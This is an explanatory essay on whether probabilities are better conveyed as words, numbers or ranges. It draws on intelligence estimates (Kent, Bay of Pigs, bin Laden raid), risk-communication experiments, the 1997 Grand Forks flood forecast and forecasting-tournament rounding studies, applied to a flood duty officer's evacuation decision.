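In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members the same question, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

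The board members had reviewed and approved the text together without noticing that they disagreed about how likely an attack was. If anyone had proposed a number, the disagreement would have come out in the meeting.

In February 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro, and concluded that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, recounts how differently people read this. David Gray, the officer who wrote the report, later said that the Chiefs thought the odds were about three in ten and that "fair" was a warning, like a grade of C. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, remembered taking it that way. The head of the Marine Corps thought the plan "should have accomplished the mission". President Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan, and after the invasion failed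 at the Bay of Pigs he wondered why nobody had warned him.

Gray regretted not insisting on a percentage. It would probably have helped, but the memorandum had other problems. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a "favorable assessment" of the chance of initial military success and said that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or on more troops. "30%" alone would have left some readers unsure which kind of success it referred to. The memorandum also assessed an earlier plan, which was to land near the port of Trinidad, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*. McNamara, who said he had understood that the plan would probably fail, supported it because he thought the United States would not get a better opportunity.

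### Why not define the words?

Kent's solution was a probability lexicon, an official list that assigns numerical ranges to verbal probabilities. He and a colleague, Max Foster, first listed eleven phrases and assigned odds to each, but their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and settled on five levels. Some colleagues liked the chart and others laughed at it, and Kent gave up hope of printing it in every estimate.

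Lexicons have since become standard in Western intelligence agencies. The table compares Kent's with the current US and NATO scales.

| Kent's chart | US intelligence | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Highly likely: over 90% |
| | Very likely: 80–95% | |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 60–90% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Even chance: 40–60% |
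| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 10–40% |
| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Highly unlikely: under 10% |

American analysts call an 85% chance "very likely", but NATO analysts call it only "likely", so an officer who works with both has to remember whose report they are reading.

The ranges are also too wide for many emergency decisions. The duty officer's action threshold, for example, is 10%. On the American scale, a 6% chance and an 18% chance are both "very unlikely", but the officer should let the residents sleep at 6% and wake them at 18%. Even an officer who knows the lexicon by heart can't tell from the phrase which chance is meant.

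Most readers don't know the official table of probability phrases and their numerical ranges by heart, and many won't look it up. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as one saying that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep deteriorating. After each sentence, participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers had in mind. One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the official table, a third could see the official range by moving the mouse over the phrase, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the phrase.

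Only 47% of the people with the link clicked it, and those who did clicked for about two of the eight sentences. About the same share used the mouse-over feature, although the instructions mentioned it. People who used these aids interpreted the words somewhat more accurately, but still did much worse than people who had the numbers in front of them.

### Words, numbers or both?

David Mandel and Daniel Irwin (2021) tested numbers without words, which Wintle and colleagues had not done, in a study of 1,202 Canadians and Americans. Everyone read about a group of 1,000 displaced civilians in danger and saw NATO's probability scale. They then read an analyst's judgement of how likely it was that half of the civilians would survive (or, in another version, die). Some people saw only the word "likely" or "unlikely", some saw the word followed by its official range, and some saw only the range,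 such as "a 60%–90% chance".

Both studies counted how many of the readers' best estimates fell inside the official range. They also measured how well each reader's lowest-to-highest range matched the official one, but in different ways. Wintle and colleagues divided the overlap between the two ranges by the whole span they covered. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 points out of 19, so the reader scores 53%. With this method, a narrow range can score low even when it lies entirely inside the official one. A reader who thinks "likely" means 60–65% scores only 20% against the American range of 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin used the share of the reader's range that lay within the official one, which would give the same reader 100%.

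| What readers saw | Best estimate in range (Wintle and colleagues) | Match of ranges (Wintle and colleagues) | Best estimate in range (Mandel and Irwin) | Match of ranges (Mandel and Irwin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 59% | 32% | 40% | 40% |
| Words with a link to the table | 64% | 39% | – | – |
| Words with the range on mouse-over | 65% | 40% | – | – |
| Words with the range in brackets | 82% | 66% | 69% | 72% |
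| Range alone | – | – | 69% | 75% |

Putting the numbers in the sentence helped a great deal in both studies, and in Mandel and Irwin's study the words added nothing. Mandel and Irwin also found that best estimates were on average about 21 points from the middle of the official range for words alone, and 14 or 15 points for the other two formats. When they reanalysed Wintle and colleagues' data using their own measure of overlap, the scores rose but numbers in brackets still had an advantage. Budescu and colleagues had already found that numbers in brackets helped readers of climate reports, and repeated the result with samples from 24 countries.

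In Mandel and Irwin's study, readers given words alone scored poorly even though they had seen the scale moments earlier. More than half of them chose to look at it again, which helped, but they still did worse than people with numbers in the sentence. Lexicons therefore fail partly because people don't look at them, and partly because people who do look don't replace their own sense of the word with the official one.

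Mandel and Irwin's readers hardly seemed to distinguish "likely" from "unlikely", and the median estimate for each was about 50%. More than a third of the people who saw only words answered within one percentage point of 50%, compared with fewer than one in ten of those who saw numbers. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people can't translate a verbal probability into a number. The scenario may also have contributed, because it had half of the civilians surviving, and a reader with no other figure might well answer 50%. Numbers still did better when Mandel and Irwin left out everyone who had answered close to 50%.

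Neither study shows that numbers lead to better decisions. Readers who were shown the official range could copy it when asked what the writer meant. Surprisingly, 18% of best estimates in Wintle and colleagues' study fell outside the range even when it was given in brackets.

Adding the official range to a word can also create a new misunderstanding. "Likely (60–90%)" looks like an analyst's estimate that the chance is between 60% and 90%, but the range only defines the word. If a flood model gives 62% and the system reports "likely (60–90%)", many people will think of something like 75%. The system loses information both when it replaces the model's estimate with a word and when it translates the word back into a range.

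### When adding words makes things worse

Studies of medicines show that combining words with numbers can be harmful, although Mandel and Irwin found no harm in it. Knapp, Gardner and Woolf (2016) told people about the side effects of a cancer treatment. One group read numbers such as "up to 1 in 10", and the other read the same numbers with words such as "common". Both groups overestimated the risks, but the group given words as well did so by far more, and its estimates varied more.

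People probably overestimate risks described in words because "common" means a much higher chance in ordinary speech than in a medicine leaflet. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes an experiment with 120 patients taking statins. Those told that a side effect was "common" estimated its chance at 34.2% on average, while those given the equivalent number estimated 8.1%. For "rare", the average estimates were 18% with the word and 2.1% with the number. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomised trials of written health information and found that the usual words consistently led people to overestimate the risk of side effects.

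"Likely" and "unlikely" fit their official ranges better. When Wintle and colleagues asked people what the words meant outside any report, the average answers were 75% and 22%, both inside the American ranges. The word and the range therefore roughly agree in "likely (60–90%)", but they conflict in "common (up to 1 in 10)", and many readers seem to settle on something in between. Organisations that want to keep words could define them closer to ordinary usage, as several researchers have proposed, but ordinary usage varies with context. The average estimate for "unlikely" was 29% when Wintle and colleagues' participants read it in intelligence reports, and 48% in an experiment about investment advice described below.

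Experience with a lexicon may not solve this. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who learn to associate particular phrases with particular numbers, but whose interpretations still varied with context. The seriousness of an event also tends to affect how people read a probability word. An "unlikely" flood may not sound equally unlikely in a car park and a trailer park, even if the writer used the same definition for both.

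### What words say about what to do

"There is a small chance of a flood" and "a flood is unlikely" can describe the same probability, but the first draws attention to the flood happening and the second to it not happening. Psychologists call this the directionality of a phrase, and it can have a large effect on choices. Wintle and colleagues describe a study in which nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would help as when told its benefit was "quite uncertain". Another group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

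Kent had noticed the problem in a 1964 footnote, where he imagined an analyst who wanted to report a 30% chance of something important. Kent's chart required "improbable" or "unlikely", but he thought those words would probably sound much more negative than the analyst intended. The duty officer's flood forecast has the same problem. All three scales allow "unlikely" for a 30% chance, though Kent preferred "probably not". But the word suggests that the officer should do nothing, which is the wrong decision when the threshold for acting is 10%.

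*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) tested how these implied recommendations affect trust. In two experiments, with 258 and 601 participants, people imagined consulting a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser said that a large rise in its price was "unlikely" or "likely", or gave a chance of about 20% or 70% (25% or 75% in the second experiment). Participants then read that they had followed the forecast, investing only if the chance was high, and learned what happened to the stock. They rated the forecast's accuracy, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved and how much they would trust the adviser in future.

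When the forecast was low, people thought better of the adviser who had given a number if the stock rose, and of the one who had said "unlikely" if it fell. For high forecasts, the choice of words or numbers made no difference. Collins and Mandel argue that people take "unlikely" as advice not to invest, and praise or blame the adviser for that advice. They consider "a 25% chance" more ambiguous, because it refers to a rise and leaves people to decide whether 25% is enough.

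Other results from the second experiment support this. People thought that "unlikely" conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, and that numbers conveyed a probability more clearly than a recommendation. The adviser's credibility also depended on whether the implied recommendation had turned out well. Once Collins and Mandel controlled for this, the gap between the stated probability and the outcome had almost no further effect on credibility, even among people who had seen a number.

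An agency that calls rare disasters "unlikely" will therefore gain a little extra trust each time nothing happens, and lose more trust when a disaster comes. That may do more harm than good if people need to trust the agency most just after a disaster. However, the experiments used a single imaginary investment, and people may respond differently when lives are at stake.

Writers can also use directionality to influence readers without stating anything false. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, studied people communicating numerical estimates, including academic researchers reporting results to government policymakers, and found that the senders used language strategically to persuade. A forecaster who believes the chance is 57% but wants people to act can say "it is probable" and let them imagine a higher figure. Collins and Mandel recommend separating the forecast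 from any advice, using numbers for the forecast and giving explicit reasons for the advice.

### Combining several estimates

Emergency decisions often depend on more than one estimate. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the river will top the levee and, if it does, a 60% chance that the water will reach the trailer park. The chance of a flood at the park is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. If the officer's messages use "likely" for both estimates, a reader can easily conclude that a flood at the park is likely too.

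Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, studied how well people average and multiply probabilities given as words or numbers. People who were better with numbers did better on the numerical problems, but not on the verbal ones. Participants also translated the same words into numbers inconsistently within a short session, even though the context hadn't changed. Kent had joked that if "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it is likely" ought to mean about 56%.

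People also combine forecasts of the same event differently depending on whether the forecasts are in words or numbers. Mislavsky and Gaertig found that when two advisers each give a 60% chance, people tend to average them and say 60%. When both advisers say "likely", people tend to treat the second opinion as further support and conclude that the event is more likely than either adviser said.

Either response can be right. Suppose that one storm in ten of this kind floods the park, and that a river gauge and a radar reading would each raise the chance to 60% on its own. If the two readings are independent evidence, the chance given both is about 95%, and averaging to 60% is badly wrong. But if two flood models both rely on the same rainfall forecast, the second may add almost nothing, and 60% is about right. Numbers let an officer do the calculation, but the officer also needs to know whether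 the forecasts rely on the same evidence, and neither "60%" nor "likely" includes that information.

### What can be said for words?

Several studies have found that, on average, people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them as numbers. They prefer giving words partly because words are easier and more natural to produce, though a vague forecast is also harder to prove wrong. That convenience matters when an experienced officer has to brief colleagues over the radio, but much less when a computer model has already produced a percentage, since converting it into words takes extra work.

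A better argument for words is that they don't imply more knowledge than the writer has. Kent worried that his eleven original levels made unjustified distinctions, and many analysts fear that a percentage will make a guess look like a measurement. Percentages also don't end all confusion. President Obama's advisers gave him several for the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan, and he did not find them very helpful. But a vague word expresses doubt about an estimate poorly, because readers can't tell whether "possibly" means a low probability or weak evidence. A range such as "20–40%", with a sentence about the evidence behind it, is much more informative.

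Resistance to numbers may also fade with practice. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added scores out of ten to its verbal probabilities from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Members of the unit objected at first because they thought the scores would look scientific, but they got used to them. The head of the trial reported that the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgements.

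Readers who are bad with numbers also have trouble with lexicons, which weakens the argument some people make that words suit them better. In both Wintle and colleagues' study and Mandel and Irwin's, people with weaker numerical skills were worse at working out what the writer meant. An official definition of "likely" is a set of numbers, which these readers have to remember as well as understand.

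Kent called the colleagues who opposed his chart "poets", but admitted that they had one very good argument. Many readers are poets too, and take away only a general impression however carefully the writer chooses the odds. It therefore makes sense for the writer to choose that impression deliberately. The duty officer, though, needs an impression of whether the chance is high enough to act on. Ordinary probability words don't give one, because they divide the scale at 50% and the officer's threshold is 10%.

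The experiments comparing words with numbers differ from the officer's situation in several ways. They concern the probabilities of events, but their participants were mostly members of the public or patients, and the forecasts in the main experiments came from human analysts and advisers rather than machines. None of the main experiments reports a time limit. Words might have an advantage when people have only seconds to read a message, since "unlikely" suggests an action, while readers have to compare "30%" with a threshold. But in the officer's case, at 2:10 a.m., "unlikely" suggests leaving the residents asleep.

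## Does a precise figure seem more certain than it is?

"False precision" can refer to either of two objections to figures such as 23.4%. One is that the figure is finer than the evidence behind it, because no forecaster can tell 23.4% from 22% or 25%. The other is that readers will take a precise figure as a sign of strong evidence. Either objection can be true without the other. An officer who knows that the software always prints one decimal place can ignore the meaningless digit, so it does no harm. Another officer may trust a round 20% too much just because it is a number.

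### Forty-nine feet at Grand Forks

In late February 1997 the US National Weather Service estimated how high the Red River would rise that spring at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and neighbouring East Grand Forks, Minnesota. Its timetable of the flood shows an outlook of 47.5 feet with no more rain or snow, and 49 feet with normal amounts. The record, from 1979, was 48.8 feet.

Forecasters repeated the 49-foot figure for more than six weeks. A blizzard on 5 and 6 April brought another one to three inches of precipitation. Forecasters then stopped saying that the figure assumed normal precipitation, since more than that had already fallen, but they kept the figure while they surveyed the new snow. On 14 April they forecast a crest of 50 feet. They raised this to as much as 52 feet on the evening of the 17th, 53 the next morning and 54 that night, when levees were already failing on both sides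 of the river.

The National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003) explains that city officials added a three-foot buffer to the 49-foot forecast and prepared for 52 feet. The river reached 54.35 feet, according to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*. The flood killed nobody directly, but the National Weather Service's *Executive Summary* puts the damage around the two cities at $3.6 billion.

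*Service Delivery*, a chapter of the National Weather Service's review of the disaster, concluded that many users had "developed a false sense of precision". The 49-foot figure was roughly a middle estimate. In 12 outlooks for East Grand Forks between 1980 and 1997, the river had equalled or exceeded the higher of the two forecast figures six times. Yet many people took 47.5 and 49 feet as the lowest and highest levels possible. Some thought 49 feet was certain, and others allowed for an error of 2% to 10%. On 8 April the local newspaper told readers that experts still expected a "maximum 49-foot crest", according to an analysis by Roger Pielke, who interviewed local decision makers that May. The analysis is quoted in Oceanography in the 21st Century's *El Niño Policy Issues*.

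Extra digits probably had little to do with this, since people remembered a round 49 feet. The agency's reviewers blamed weeks of repetition and the fact that 49 feet was barely above the level of a flood the city had survived. The 1979 forecast had also been 49 feet, and it was right to within a few inches.

The outlook gave no margin of error. The agency's river model could not calculate one, but the National Research Council points out that the agency could have estimated one from past forecasts. Forecasts of earlier floods had been off by about 10%, or five feet, so the council concluded that the science did not justify a single number, although city officials wanted one.

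The Grand Forks forecast was a river level, not a probability, so it is limited evidence about percentages. "49 feet" leaves out the uncertainty that "a 30% chance of topping the levee" expresses. A probability might have helped the city. Suppose the possible crests followed a bell curve centred on 49 feet. If five feet was a typical error (one standard deviation), the chance of a crest above 52 feet was about 27%. If five feet was an unusually large error (two standard deviations), the chance was about 12%. Either figure would have shown officials that their buffer might well fail, while still giving them a single number.

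It is unclear whether residents would have acted on information about the forecast's uncertainty. The mayor of East Grand Forks said in MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007) that they would have been better prepared if forecasters had stressed it, but that is easy to believe in hindsight. In *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, Todhunter (2011) faults both forecasters and decision makers for concentrating on the most likely outcome and neglecting the worst case.

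The agency did start giving probabilities in its seasonal outlooks. In 2009 it gave a 50% chance that the Red River would reach 38.6 feet at Fargo (MPR News, *Forecasters project major Red River flooding*, 2009). That level is more precise than any in the 1997 outlook, but the 50% makes it hard to mistake for a maximum. Short-term forecasts improved more slowly. *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management* (Hoss, 2013) found that emergency managers were still getting single water levels for the next four days, which could be off by several feet.

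### Do numbers create an illusion of rigour?

Many intelligence officials have worried that readers would trust a percentage for the same reasons that Grand Forks trusted the 49-foot forecast. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, warned that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". He asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, "beyond greater conviction". The US intelligence agencies wrote in a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of report, that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".

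Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, knew of no direct test in national security of the fear that percentages create an illusion of rigour, so they ran one. They reasoned that this illusion could do harm by making officials more willing to act, making good prospects look better and bad ones worse, or making officials less willing to wait for more information.

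The participants read hypothetical cases about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. In the middle version of the rescue case, analysts think it "likely" that the Islamic State is holding three American aid workers at a compound in Syria. If the hostages are there, special forces are "very likely" to bring them out alive. There is an "even chance" that US soldiers will be hurt or killed, and civilian casualties are "unlikely". Other participants read the same case with these phrases replaced by 65%, 80%, 50% and 35%. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported the mission and waiting for more information.

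A group of 208 national security officials read all three cases, each in an optimistic, middle or pessimistic version. Another 199 officials read only the middle version of the rescue case. Most of the officials were US military officers at about the rank of colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilians from government agencies. The researchers also gave the three cases to 1,458 members of the public online.

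Among the 199 officials, average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages. Support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. Both differences are fairly large and in the opposite direction from what Lowenthal's warning would suggest.

Across all the cases, percentages lowered support for acting by only 0.10 points among the 208 officials, which was not statistically significant, compared with 0.45 points among the public. But on the middle version of the rescue, the officials' support fell by 0.92 points, much as it did in the other sample. Percentages did not reliably raise support in any of the cases, even when the odds were good, and people who saw percentages were more willing to wait.

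Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser leave open why percentages made people more cautious. Part of the reason may be that percentages let readers calculate the mission's chance of success. The rescue works only if the hostages are at the compound and the soldiers can get them out, and the chance of both is 0.65 × 0.80 = 52%. If the raid fails, the hostages will almost certainly die. A reader who sees "likely" and "very likely" can easily miss that the mission is close to a coin toss. Many people also take "likely" to mean closer to 75% than 65%. If these are the reasons, the percentages kept officials from being too hopeful rather than making them timid.

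The experiment does not show whether very precise percentages mislead people. All the percentages were multiples of five, so the study did not compare 65% with 64.7%. Both versions also warned that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information, which may have prevented an illusion of rigour that a percentage alone would have created. The study involved professional users and probabilities of events, but the estimates came from human analysts rather than a machine, and the researchers did not impose a deadline.

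The lower support for acting may not carry over to the duty officer at the trailer park, because calling off an evacuation leaves people at risk from the flood, whereas calling off a hostage rescue avoids a risk. The greater willingness to wait is more worrying. Waiting for more information might well improve a decision about a hostage rescue, but an officer with ten minutes to decide can easily wait too long.

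### What if people have to produce the numbers themselves?

The same researchers found a problem with percentages when people had to make their own estimates. The 208 officials and 1,561 members of the public answered 35 questions about foreign affairs, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages, and others chose from seven phrases running from "remote" to "almost certain".

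To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers put all the answers on the same seven-step scale. The officials who gave percentages were overconfident, which made their Brier scores 14% worse than those of the officials who chose phrases. Their answers averaged 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 points for the officials who used words, and their more extreme answers were wrong too often.

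Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Someone who picks "remote" may mean a 3% chance, but the researchers counted that answer as anything from 0% to 14%. When the researchers used people's ordinary interpretations of the phrases instead, the officials' gap shrank to 6%. Poor forecasters also accounted for much of the gap. Among people with better-than-average scores, those who used numbers did about as well as those who used words.

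This matters for an emergency office that asks its staff to write down their own percentages, and training might help. A computer model can also be overconfident. To correct that, its developers have to check its estimates against what happened, because having it print words instead of numbers would not fix the problem.

### What does rounding lose?

Lowenthal's question about 6-in-10 and 7-in-10 has an answer, at least for political forecasts. Between 2011 and 2015, volunteers recruited by the Good Judgment Project for a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies' research office estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean nuclear test by a certain date. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 of these forecasts, on 380 questions, to see how much accuracy would be lost.

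The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bands and replaced each forecast with the middle of its band. They did this separately with seven, three and two bands. The seven bands correspond to the official American probability phrases. The three correspond to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, which analysts sometimes use as if they were probabilities. The two correspond to reports in which analysts write only "we assess" that something is true. The table shows how much worse the Brier score became on the median question.

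| Forecasters | Median Brier score before rounding | Seven official phrases | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.162 | 0.6% worse | 3.6% worse | 9.9% worse |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.100 | 0.9% worse | 11.0% worse | 30.1% worse |
| "Superforecasters" (the top 2%) | 0.032 | 1.7% worse | 54.7% worse | 141.7% worse |
| Everyone | 0.121 | 0.9% worse | 7.3% worse | 22.1% worse |

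Rounding therefore removed useful information from the forecasts, and the best forecasters lost the most. But the larger percentages can make the losses seem bigger than they were, because superforecasters' scores were close to zero to begin with. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7% raises the penalty to 0.0049, which is about twelve times as much but still tiny.

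Rounding forecasts into seven bands lost little accuracy on average, and Lowenthal was partly right about the middle of the scale. Rounding forecasts between 57% and 71% to a single value made scores only about 2% worse for forecasters as a whole. For superforecasters, rounding did the most damage below 14% and above 86%. But rounding ordinary forecasters' most extreme estimates slightly improved the median score, as one would expect if many were overconfident.

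A Brier score doesn't reflect how a forecast will be used. With a 10% threshold for evacuation, the duty officer should let the residents sleep at 8% but wake them at 12%, so rounding both figures to 10% removes the information needed to decide. The difference between 40% and 43% is almost as large, but it doesn't affect the decision because the officer should evacuate either way.

Even the difference between 8% and 12% shouldn't be exaggerated. With evacuation costing 10 and an unprotected flood 100, as before, a wrong decision at either figure costs 2 on average, whereas ignoring a 40% chance costs 30. A model that gives 8% one night and 12% another may also not reliably distinguish the two levels of risk. Checking this would take roughly 450 storms at each figure for the expected gap in flood rates to be twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out chance. Few river gauges have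 records of that many comparable storms.

The tournament is a limited guide to emergencies. The forecasts came from human volunteers and looked ahead 76 days on average. Nobody made decisions based on them, and the researchers rounded numerical forecasts instead of asking some people to forecast in words. The study does show that fine distinctions in complicated subjects can be meaningful, though how fine they can usefully be depends on the forecaster. The average superforecaster's estimates supported about 11 bands, each about nine percentage points wide, and the method was designed to err toward too few bands.

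Some people round their estimates out of modesty. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, gives the example of a 12% guess that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan this year. Saying "10%" sounds less presumptuous, but readers can't tell whether the forecaster rounded the figure or means 10%. Lewis would keep the 12% and say separately how firm it is. The officer would then see a figure above the threshold and be told that it could easily change.

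### Do precise numbers make an adviser look like an expert?

Psychologists have found that people prefer precise advisers, at least when the advice is about quantities. In a 2014 study by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, participants estimated prices in a game like *The Price Is Right*. They first saw suggestions from audience members, then chose some of those people to help with later estimates. They were more likely to choose people whose suggestions had been more precise, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*.

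Preferring a more precise estimate can be reasonable when it comes from a person. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed people's estimates of uncertain quantities and found that the more precise ones tended to be more accurate, and that the people who gave them tended to be more confident. Someone who says that a drive takes 49 minutes has probably timed it. This connection doesn't hold for software, because a program can print 23.4% whether it has fifty years of river data or almost none.

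Precision also means something different for a probability than for a price. Someone who says a car costs $18,465 seems to claim an error of a few dollars, while "about $18,000" allows for hundreds. But a forecaster who says 60.3% isn't claiming to be surer that the river will flood than one who says 60%. A forecaster who wants to sound surer gives a more extreme estimate, such as 95%, rather than a more precise one.

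Extreme estimates can also impress some people. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tended to see it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed to justify it.

The most relevant evidence on probabilities comes from experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, which Collins and Mandel summarise. Forecasters described an event as "unlikely", as having a 20% chance, or as having a 10–30% chance. Before people learned what happened, the format made no significant difference to the forecasters' credibility. After the unlikely event occurred, people thought better of forecasters who had used numbers than of those who had said "unlikely", but forecasters who gave the range kept as much credibility as those who gave the single figure. If people treated precision as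 a sign of expertise, they should have rated the forecasters who gave the single figure more highly.

There is less evidence about machine estimates. *Missing Pieces* (2024) describes a field study of gig drivers who used an AI tool that estimated their earnings. The researchers expected drivers to trust finer estimates more and ranges less, but found no significant differences in trust between the designs. The drivers were experienced and used the estimates for real decisions, but the estimates were amounts of money rather than probabilities, and a driver who picks a bad shift loses far less than an officer who misjudges a flood.

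### Would a range be better?

A range is the obvious way to keep a figure from seeming too certain, and it may lower trust less than forecasters often fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports five studies in which people read facts and figures with or without a statement of uncertainty. Stating uncertainty lowered trust only slightly, and numerical ranges lowered it less than explicit verbal statements did. Adding only "about" or "estimated" did not make people see the figure as uncertain. If this also holds for probabilities, "about 23%" will do little to correct a false impression of certainty.

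Averages can hide disagreement among readers about what a range signals. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews several studies of ranges, including some on environmental health risks. Between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites an earlier study in which members of the public were not sensitive to how wide a range was.

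Professionals disagree too. When the National Weather Service asked people in the Red River basin what they wanted after the 1997 flood, some asked for a range of possible crests and others for a single best estimate. Some wanted a range only if it was narrow, about two feet, but that would have been far too narrow in 1997, so forecasters can't safely give people a narrow range just because they prefer it. Others said they would use only the highest figure.

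A range for a river level can change what people should do. Officials who expect a crest of 49 feet might build to 52, but if they know it could reach 54, they might build higher or plan to give up some streets. A range around a probability may not change the decision. Friedman, Baker and colleagues note that if a probability is equally likely to be anywhere in a range, its expected value is the middle of the range. So if the officer must decide now and the costs are as before, "30%", "20–40%" and "5–55%" all lead to the same decision.

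The range matters if the officer can wait, since it may show that the next gauge reading could settle the question. But a range as wide as 5–55% could also mislead an officer who is reluctant to wake the residents. Its lower end is below the 10% threshold, which the officer could take as a reason to do nothing, even though the average chance is three times the threshold.

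## How do leaders handle probabilities in military intelligence?

In spring 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to send special forces to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. Advisers put the chance that he was there at anywhere from 30% to 95%, and Obama concluded that it was about fifty-fifty. That was lower than their estimates implied, but it may not have been a bad guess, because national security officials are often far too confident.

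### Was bin Laden in the compound?

The CIA traced one of bin Laden's suspected couriers to a compound and told Obama about it in August 2010. Nobody had a photograph of bin Laden there. According to *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013), the evidence was also consistent with another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse living there.

Analysts reviewed the intelligence about 40 times. At a meeting in March 2011, the leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance that they had found him at 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most people said about 80%, and some went as low as 40% or 30%. These figures come from the journalist Mark Bowden, and other accounts differ slightly. In Bob Woodward's account, quoted by the blog emptywheel (2011), several assessments were 60–80%, and the head of the National Counterterrorism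 Center said about 40%.

The advisers had mostly seen the same evidence but approached it differently. The lowest estimate came from a "red team", a group the CIA had told to look for weaknesses in the case. Morell remembered the agency's mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He told Bowden that the evidence for those weapons had been "much stronger" than the evidence for bin Laden's presence, according to Reason's *Osama Bin Laden Raid Launched Amidst Debate, Thin Evidence*.

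Obama complained that the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion". Bowden (2012) quotes him as concluding, "This is 50-50". A few days after the raid, Obama called it "a 55/45 situation" in *Interview With Steve Kroft on CBS "60 Minutes"* (The American Presidency Project, 2011).

The stakes were high, but the debate lasted weeks, and the CIA had been gathering evidence for months. Delay carried a risk, since the people in the compound might notice the surveillance and leave, but nobody had to interpret a 60% estimate within minutes. The estimates also came from people rather than a machine.

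### What do 40% and 80% add up to?

Friedman and Zeckhauser think the president's confusion was avoidable. They distinguish the probability that bin Laden was in the compound from analytic confidence, which is how well founded that estimate was. For example, someone who has studied a close election for months and someone who has never heard of the candidates may both give one candidate a 50% chance, but only the first person has good grounds for the estimate.

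You can express even a poorly founded belief as a single number. Suppose you can win a prize either by betting that bin Laden is in the compound or by drawing a red marble from an urn in which 30 of the 100 marbles are red. If you prefer to bet on bin Laden, you must think there is at least a 30% chance he is there. You can find the probability you believe by changing the number of red marbles until you have no preference between the two bets.

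If one adviser says 40%, another says 80%, and you find them equally credible, the combined probability is ½ × 40% + ½ × 80% = 60%. This is the chance of drawing a red marble if you pick at random between two urns of 100 marbles, one with 40 red and the other with 80. Acting as though the probability were 50% gives the lower estimate more weight than the higher one. If you find the higher estimate twice as credible, the combined probability is about 67%.

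Obama heard estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, which average 69%. To reach his own estimate of 50%, he would have had to give about three-quarters of the weight to the lowest, which came from people whose job was to be sceptical. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that he favoured the low figures out of caution, or defaulted to fifty-fifty, as people often do when a question is complicated.

A simple average of the estimates isn't necessarily right. Most people at the meeting said about 80%, so following the majority would give a higher figure than the average. But the team leader who said 95% may have been too attached to the case, which would be a reason to give that estimate less weight. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to consider these issues before they brief the president, who may barely know the people giving the estimates.

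Obama ordered the raid at an estimate of 50%, so his threshold for acting must have been below that, and an estimate of 69% would only have given him more reason to go ahead. A president who wanted at least a 60% chance would have called off the raid at 50% and launched it at 69%.

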